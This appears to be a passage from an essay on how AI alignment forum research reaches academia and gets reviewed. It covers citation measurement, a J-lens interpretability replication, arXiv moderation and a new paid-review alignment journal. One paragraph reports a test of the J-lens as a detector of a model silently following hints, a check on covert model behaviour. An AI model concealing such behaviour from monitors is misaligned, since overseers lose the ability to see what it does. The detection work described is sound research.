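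Hobbhahn and Chan recommended deciding case by case how widely to share research. They advised sharing work widely if it had little potential to advance capabilities, and first sharing riskier work with a few trusted people and organisations. They warned that publishing five minor papers without harm would be little evidence that a major one was safe, because a handful of decisions would probably account for most of the harm or benefit.

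The researchers who were consulted disagreed about how openly to share interpretability research. Nate Soares of MIRI wanted a large interpretability community whose members shared findings freely with each other but with no one else. Nanda thought that what researchers worked on mattered more than where they published it, and that newcomers worried far too much about causing harm. Stephen Casper, another interpretability researcher, argued that it was often better not to do work that was too dangerous to publish.

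One of the cases behind the debate was H3, a language model design that drew on research into induction heads, the attention heads that copy earlier patterns. In a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan later wrote that he knew of no real capability advance from published interpretability work that had lasted as models grew. He didn't think this settled the matter, because few new designs survive, which makes each failure weak evidence, and a single success could have a large effect.

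This is an argument against posting on the forums as much as on arXiv, because anyone can read the forums. Turning a post into a paper mainly increases the number of people who see it, so the argument is weakest for work that is already popular. Nanda's grokking post, for example, had circulated among academics through Twitter before any conference accepted the work.

### How to measure uptake

Well-known posts are a poor guide to how often posts reach the literature, because academic use is what made many of them well known. If researchers had eventually used 1% of the 2,138 posts that Kirchner and colleagues collected, that would be about 21 posts, and 20% would be about 430. People who discuss the subject would probably mention the same few examples in either case.

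Two different rates matter here, and measuring them requires different samples. The first is the share of machine learning papers that cite a post. The conference data would be a good starting point, since researchers could check the references of all 2,328 safety papers and a random sample of the other 53,466. If *p* is the share of safety papers that cite a post and *q* is the share of the others that do, the overall rate is

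*rate = (2,328 · p + 53,466 · q) / 55,794*

If *p* is 10% and *q* is 0.1%, the overall rate would be about 0.5%, or 286 papers, 53 of them outside safety. A study of safety papers alone would miss those 53, which would be the best evidence that the forums had reached people outside the field.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) offers a model for the procedure. Its preregistered plan calls for drawing a random sample of at least 30 alignment papers from four areas, having two people code each paper, and reporting how often they agree. But 30 papers are too few to study something as rare as citations to forum posts. If 2% of papers cited a post, a random sample of 30 would include no such paper 55% of the time.

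The search should cover web addresses, post titles and usernames, and someone should read a subset of the reference lists by hand to see how many citations it missed. The corrected total is

*citations = citations found / share of citations the search catches*

so 90 citations found by a search that catches 75% would imply about 120. Two people should then read the sentence around each citation, without seeing each other's answers, and decide whether the paper uses the post's idea or only mentions it.

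The second rate is the share of posts that academics eventually use. To measure it, researchers would take a random sample of one year's posts, including those with little karma, and follow them for perhaps five years. They would record whether anyone cited each post, whether its authors turned it into a paper, and whether anyone outside their circle used that paper.

Rediscovery would take the most work to detect, because there may be no reference to find. Kirchner and colleagues built a prototype that takes a post's address and finds articles with similar vectors. Such a tool could suggest papers to compare, but a specialist would still have to judge whether two results were the same and look for signs that one group knew of the other's work.

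Researchers could use the same data to test Brauner's claim by pairing each converted post with an unconverted one of similar age, topic and karma, and seeing which was used more. Converted posts would probably be used somewhat more even if being on arXiv made no difference, because authors are more likely to spend a hundred hours converting a post they already think is important.

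## How forum research is reviewed

Established members of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum can publish without approval, so nearly all checking of their work happens afterwards. Readers comment and vote, sometimes within the hour, and LessWrong asks its users to review posts a year or more later. ArXiv's moderators screen posts submitted as preprints. Since October 2026, anyone working on alignment theory has also been able to submit to a journal with paid referees.

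### Comments and votes: the J-lens in 2026

Forum readers can do a lot to check a result that is famous and easy to test. One example is the J-lens, Anthropic's tool for decoding an activation into words the model is likely to output. Before announcing it in July 2026, Anthropic sent a draft of the paper to an outside interpretability researcher and asked for a public review. Because the researcher had the draft early, *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* could include a replication as well as an opinion. Conferences take about four months to reach a decision, and their reviewers seldom rerun experiments.

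The reviewer split the paper into four claims and assessed each separately. They believed that models keep intermediate results in a shared "cognitive space", and that the J-lens reads this space better than the logit lens does. They found the claim that the J-lens is useful for auditing models somewhat persuasive. They declined to judge whether the space resembles the global workspace that some neuroscientists think exists in the brain.

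The reviewer also considered a rival explanation for some of the evidence. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might work out "France" and then "Paris", or it might combine a general direction for Frenchness with one for capital cities, without using France as a step. In Anthropic's experiments, swapping the intermediate word in the middle layers changed the answer more than swapping the answer itself did. The reviewer found the rival explanation, which doesn't predict this result, too unlikely to worry about.

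The replication used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and two MATS participants worked on it. Building a J-lens requires many backward passes, the computations that yield derivatives:

*backward passes = number of texts × length of the activation vector*

Small GPT-2 uses vectors of 768 numbers. At that size, Anthropic's 1,000 texts would take 768,000 passes, and the 25 texts used for Qwen would take 19,200. In Anthropic's own tests, ten texts did almost as well as 1,000. A coding agent given the paper did the job fairly well.

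The reviewer reported replicating the core claims, but the individual results were mixed. Tests on several languages and on misspelled words succeeded. The reviewer also counted a test of associated concepts as a success, although the scores looked poor, because relevant words ranked far above irrelevant ones. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, the reverse of Anthropic's result. The reviewer attributed this to questions that were too easy for Qwen. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed altogether, either because of a mistake in the experiment or because Qwen is a weaker model. These explanations are plausible, but the people who ran the tests also decided which failures mattered.

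Another forum user, a self-described beginner with an Intel Mac who had AI write all the code, got a negative result on GPT-2. They built a J-lens from 30 texts and compared it with the logit lens by how highly each ranked the model's own next token on 60 new prompts. On the smallest GPT-2, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers. In early layers the J-lens typically ranked the token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1 and 43. On the next size up, the user reported that the J-lens won at one layer out of 23, with a rank of 221 against 220 for the logit lens. As printed, those figures show a narrow loss, because a lower rank is better.

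The small sample probably doesn't explain the result, since refitting the lens on 150 texts changed almost nothing and Anthropic had found that ten were nearly enough. The choice of test matters more. Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that the J-lens predicts the next token worse than the logit lens through most of the network, so the beginner's main result agrees with the paper it was meant to challenge. The logit lens also works unusually well on the GPT-2 family.

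A second result is harder to dismiss because the J-lens also did worse at picking up words that the model will say later, which is supposed to be its strength. For tokens one to five places ahead, it trailed by 8 to 9 nats on small GPT-2, and a gap of 8 nats means a probability about 3,000 times lower. On the larger model, the gap widened with distance, from 5.0 to 7.3 nats. This is evidence against the J-lens on small, old models. It doesn't contradict the Qwen replication, which tested for intermediate concepts and whether changing them changed the answer.

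The post is most useful for the misleading result it describes. When the user kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens matrix, the J-lens now performed best at 7 of 11 layers. The user then checked its top predictions and found only nine different ones across all 60 prompts, all filler such as commas and spaces. A lens that always predicts common tokens can get a good rank without reading anything from the activation. Another forum user's comment about token frequency had prompted some of this checking.

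A commenter on the review of the Anthropic paper reported a further test of whether a J-lens could detect that a model was silently following hints. The lens scored 0.746 and a standard method that only counts words scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the pass mark set in advance. On control inputs with nothing to detect, the lens scored 0.591, with a range of 0.532 to 0.659. The commenter described this as chance, but chance for a detector is usually 0.5, in which case the whole range is slightly above it.

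Within a few weeks, forum readers had produced a replication, a partial failure and a preregistered test, none of which a referee would normally supply. But Anthropic had arranged the best of these before publication. No one had arranged a check of the beginner's post, and its claim to have tested the J-lens's central purpose needed a correction that an expert reader could have given in a sentence. Votes don't help with this, because a post can score highly without anyone checking its numbers.

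### A second look after a year

In December 2019 LessWrong began an annual Review, in which users reconsider posts that are at least a year old. It has three stages. Users nominate posts with preliminary votes, then write reviews of them, then vote again on those that remain. The details have varied from year to year, but the final vote works on a budget. In a typical version each voter has 500 points, and a vote of strength *n* costs

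*cost = n(n + 1) / 2*

A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, a vote of 4 uses 10 and a vote of 9 uses 45. With the same budget, a voter can give eleven posts a 9, for a total strength of 99, or fifty posts a 4, for a total of 200. Because each increase in strength takes more points than the last, voters have to think about which posts they care about most. Votes can also be negative.

The review is deliberately delayed so that reviewers can judge a post by what followed. By 2024, readers could see whether other researchers had built on the grokking post, which they could not have known in August 2022. Some of the frankest reviews have come from authors assessing their own work. Nanda, in his later review of the grokking post, and Sharkey, in his retrospective on the sparse autoencoder report, both admit faults in the work, and their assessments are more informative than the posts' karma.

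There is only anecdotal evidence, though, that the Review changes anyone's judgement of technical work. Voters choose the posts they found most valuable, and they can reward an influential idea without checking whether the experiment behind it holds up. Reviewers also make mistakes. One review of the glitch token post wrongly supposed that the problem had almost disappeared in newer models. The original post also stays the same after a critical review unless the author edits it, so readers who find the post through a paper's reference list may never see the criticism.

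### Posts written with AI

Comment review depends on experts' limited time, and language models can produce plausible technical prose faster than anyone can read it. In March 2025 LessWrong's moderators responded with a policy on AI writing. They did not want unedited or lightly edited model output, but authors could use a model as an assistant if they added substantial value, verified what they included and vouched for all of it. The moderators suggested spending at least a minute on every 50 words, or half an hour on a 1,500-word post.

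A rule about AI text can catch a post that nobody, including its author, has read closely, but it can't establish whether a carefully edited claim is true. In the GPT-2 experiment, the author disclosed that AI had written the code and explained the results. The code passed two sensible checks. For example, its output exactly matched the logit lens when the J-lens matrix was set to the identity. The weakness was in the choice of what to measure, which no rule about AI text would have caught.

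### What arXiv's moderators filter

ArXiv's moderators check a submission's type and apparent seriousness, not its claims, and usually decide within days. They rejected Nanda's first upload as a blog post. The 300-hour rule of thumb about seriousness came from Dan Hendrycks in the same forum discussion. He reported that moderators had warned some professors that papers at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project would probably be rejected. He also advised following the layout of a major conference and choosing the category carefully, with "Computers and Society" for conceptual work.

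Hendrycks's 300-hour figure is advice, not arXiv policy. ArXiv accepted Rice and Manheim's agent foundations paper, which by their own estimates took well under 300 hours. The submission process hardly filters authors whom the system recognises. A commenter with 28 papers on arXiv said submission usually took less than 15 minutes and had never caused a problem.

Writers whose work doesn't resemble a standard paper have a harder time. Steven Byrnes hired someone to convert his series on brain-like AI into a PDF, but arXiv rejected it without giving a reason. He thought the problem might be its single-column, non-LaTeX format, its casual tone and funny pictures, or its interdisciplinary and not very mathematical content. He put it on OSF, a general research repository, and seemed untroubled.

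ArXiv has wrongly rejected some alignment work and wrongly accepted some. Its moderators twice refused the grokking analysis, most of which ICLR later accepted. They accepted a paper by Manheim on "dynamic safety envelopes", which he later called poorly researched. He said he should not have submitted it, because work by Paul Christiano and others had already superseded it. A specialist could have told him this, but moderators who look at form and topic are unlikely to notice.

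In October 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science section would no longer accept surveys and position papers until a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Moderators had been receiving large numbers of such papers, many of them easy to produce with a language model. Machine learning papers are usually posted as preprints before they are reviewed, but forum writers whose contribution is an argument or a survey now need to pass peer review first, unless they can present it as ordinary research.

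### A journal for alignment

Through the Alignment Journal, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel hope to fill the gap that Manheim encountered. The journal's published plans describe the feedback on preprints, company reports and forum posts as "extremely uneven and illegible". The J-lens illustrates both problems. Few posts attract so much expert work, and a hiring committee or funder looking at the thread would struggle to tell which objections were serious and whether anyone had answered them.

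The founders' main remedy is money. They expect to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review, and about $3,000 in total per paper. One proposed schedule, in dollars, is

*fee = q · (100 + 20 · pages) + 100 · weeks early + 300 for writing the abstract*

where *q* is 1 for a standard review and 2 for an excellent one, and the deadline is four weeks. A standard review of a 20-page paper that arrives a week early earns $600. An excellent one that arrives two weeks early, from the reviewer who also writes the abstract, earns $1,500. The founders compare this with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical American research paper costs to produce.

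They had tried a simpler version on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference run by ILIAD, an organisation for mathematical alignment research. A useful review earned $200 and an excellent one $400, and one reviewer per paper could earn another $100 for an abstract. The average came to

*2.5 reviews × $300 + $100 = $850 per paper*

Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to answer the authors afterwards. The founders concede that they couldn't separate the effect of payment from that of the conference's deadlines. The trial had no unpaid group for comparison, and when the founders described it, they had not yet paid anyone or surveyed the reviewers. ODYSSEY therefore shows that the scheme is workable, but not that it produces better reviews.

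The founders acknowledge that paying reviewers also creates problems. Reviewers may suspect that an editor pays more for favourable reports, and editors may favour their friends. Some of the most relevant reviewers can't take the money, including most staff of the UK AI Security Institute and foreign students on certain visas. The journal plans to let them direct the payment to a charity, which is a weaker incentive.

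The reviewer abstract is the more original idea. When reviews are confidential, readers normally learn only whether a paper was accepted. Here one of the reviewers writes a few paragraphs, published beside the authors' own abstract, on the paper's strengths and caveats, related earlier work, and who should read it. For example, Daniel Herrmann wrote one for an ODYSSEY paper by Abram Demski on updateless decision theory, in which an agent acts on the policy it would have chosen before seeing its evidence. The paper drew on ideas by Yudkowsky, Wei Dai and Garrabrant, who developed much of their work on the forums. Herrmann explained that the theorems rely on strong assumptions, that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic", and that the contribution was a clearer concept of a fair decision problem. An anonymous reviewer of another paper called its result a fairly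 straightforward but useful extension of known work.

Both comments give a newcomer information that karma can't. But they have a built-in bias, because authors who object to the wording and can't get it changed may withdraw the paper. The journal also publishes these abstracts only for work it accepts, so readers see the caveats on a good paper but don't learn what was wrong with a rejected one. On a forum, the criticism of a bad post stays public.

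The Alignment Journal's scope limits how much it can help the kind of research that has spread most widely beyond the forums. Under its acceptance criteria, a submission should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Editors will reject interpretability results that report findings about a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. Taken literally, this would exclude the logit lens and glitch token posts, and probably the first activation steering post. The founders also told a forum reader that they don't plan to publish replications of experiments at launch, although they welcome refutations of published results. The journal stands to help theoretical work most, since such work fills much of the Alignment Forum but barely appears at the main machine learning conferences.

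Submissions must already be on one of five preprint servers, including arXiv. The editors make exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't allow, so they could still consider a position paper excluded by arXiv's 2025 rule. But they decline position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and surveys "without deep synthesis".

Unlike LessWrong's moderators, the Alignment Journal intends to let authors and reviewers use language models freely, while holding them responsible for any model errors they repeat and asking reviewers to disclose their use. It may also buy an AI report on each paper, for about $30, and show it to reviewers only after they have submitted their own. The best evidence on such reports comes from AAAI, a large AI conference, which gave all 22,977 papers in full review for 2026 an AI-written review at a cost of less than $1 each.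 In 5,834 survey responses, people rated these above human reviews on six of nine measures, especially for finding technical errors. But only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation, and the AI reviews were typically weak at judging novelty and significance. Forum commenters who don't know the academic literature have the same weakness, so AI review would duplicate what they do well without correcting for it.

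It is not yet known whether the journal can attract people with the missing knowledge. Its senior editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, the philosopher Seth Lazar, and researchers known mainly for alignment work. The founders originally hoped to take submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. They invited selected authors first, and on 22 October 2026 a post titled *The Alignment Journal* announced that submissions were open to everyone. David Udell, from the activation steering project, was one of the post's authors. Around that time, the journal's home page showed four papers under review, with three of the nine reviewer places filled. Two of the papers had no reviewers yet. Researchers can nominate themselves as reviewers on the same page. The forums also rely on volunteers, which is one of their strengths because volunteers are usually interested in what they read.

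The journal's founders aim to publish papers about a month after submission, but they haven't yet had a chance to show that they can. If they succeed, the journal will be faster than any major conference, though still far slower than forum comments.

### The case for open comments

Some forum researchers think other fields should copy the Alignment Forum's way of reviewing work. One who had moved from neuroscience argued this in an earlier debate about whether alignment researchers ought to publish in academic venues. Journal referees discuss a paper in private while everyone else waits, the researcher wrote, but forum discussion is public, so every reader benefits from expert objections and other experts can correct them. The researcher added that neuroscientists had proposed such a system in about 2003, partly so that people could get credit for reviewing, but that habit had kept them from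 adopting it. The researcher treated mathematical rigour as a separate matter, which tags could handle by distinguishing careful work from quick write-ups.

The Qwen replication supports the point about public discussion. Anyone can read the reviewer's doubts about the two-step questions and the rough cost of another attempt. The ODYSSEY reviewers' private exchanges may have been just as careful, but readers can see only the few paragraphs that the authors agreed to.

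Critics of forum review replied that open comments let researchers feel they are making progress when a referee would see at once that they aren't. One critic, who writes for both forums and journals, thought that much forum work would be "quickly demolished as duplicative" at a peer-reviewed venue. An outsider gave the example of "semiotic physics", the application of complex dynamics to language models, which forum users were discussing as though nobody had tried it before. The dispute over related work under the activation steering post followed the same pattern, except that a knowledgeable critic happened to be reading.

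How well informal review works depends a lot on who is asking for comments. One alignment researcher with an interest in neuroscience had published no peer-reviewed papers on alignment in two years and was happy with that. He contacted neuroscientists directly and believed that far more of them knew his ideas than if he had published in journals. His critics agreed that this worked for him, but thought he was unusually energetic. They said that people starting out, especially those without a PhD, need a record that strangers can assess.

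He also mentioned that when he wrote to researchers about their neuroscience papers, they sometimes told him he might be the first person to read them closely, apart from collaborators and referees. He gave this as a reason not to bother with journals, but it is also a fair argument for them, since referees read even a paper that nobody else does, and a forum post may have no careful reader at all.
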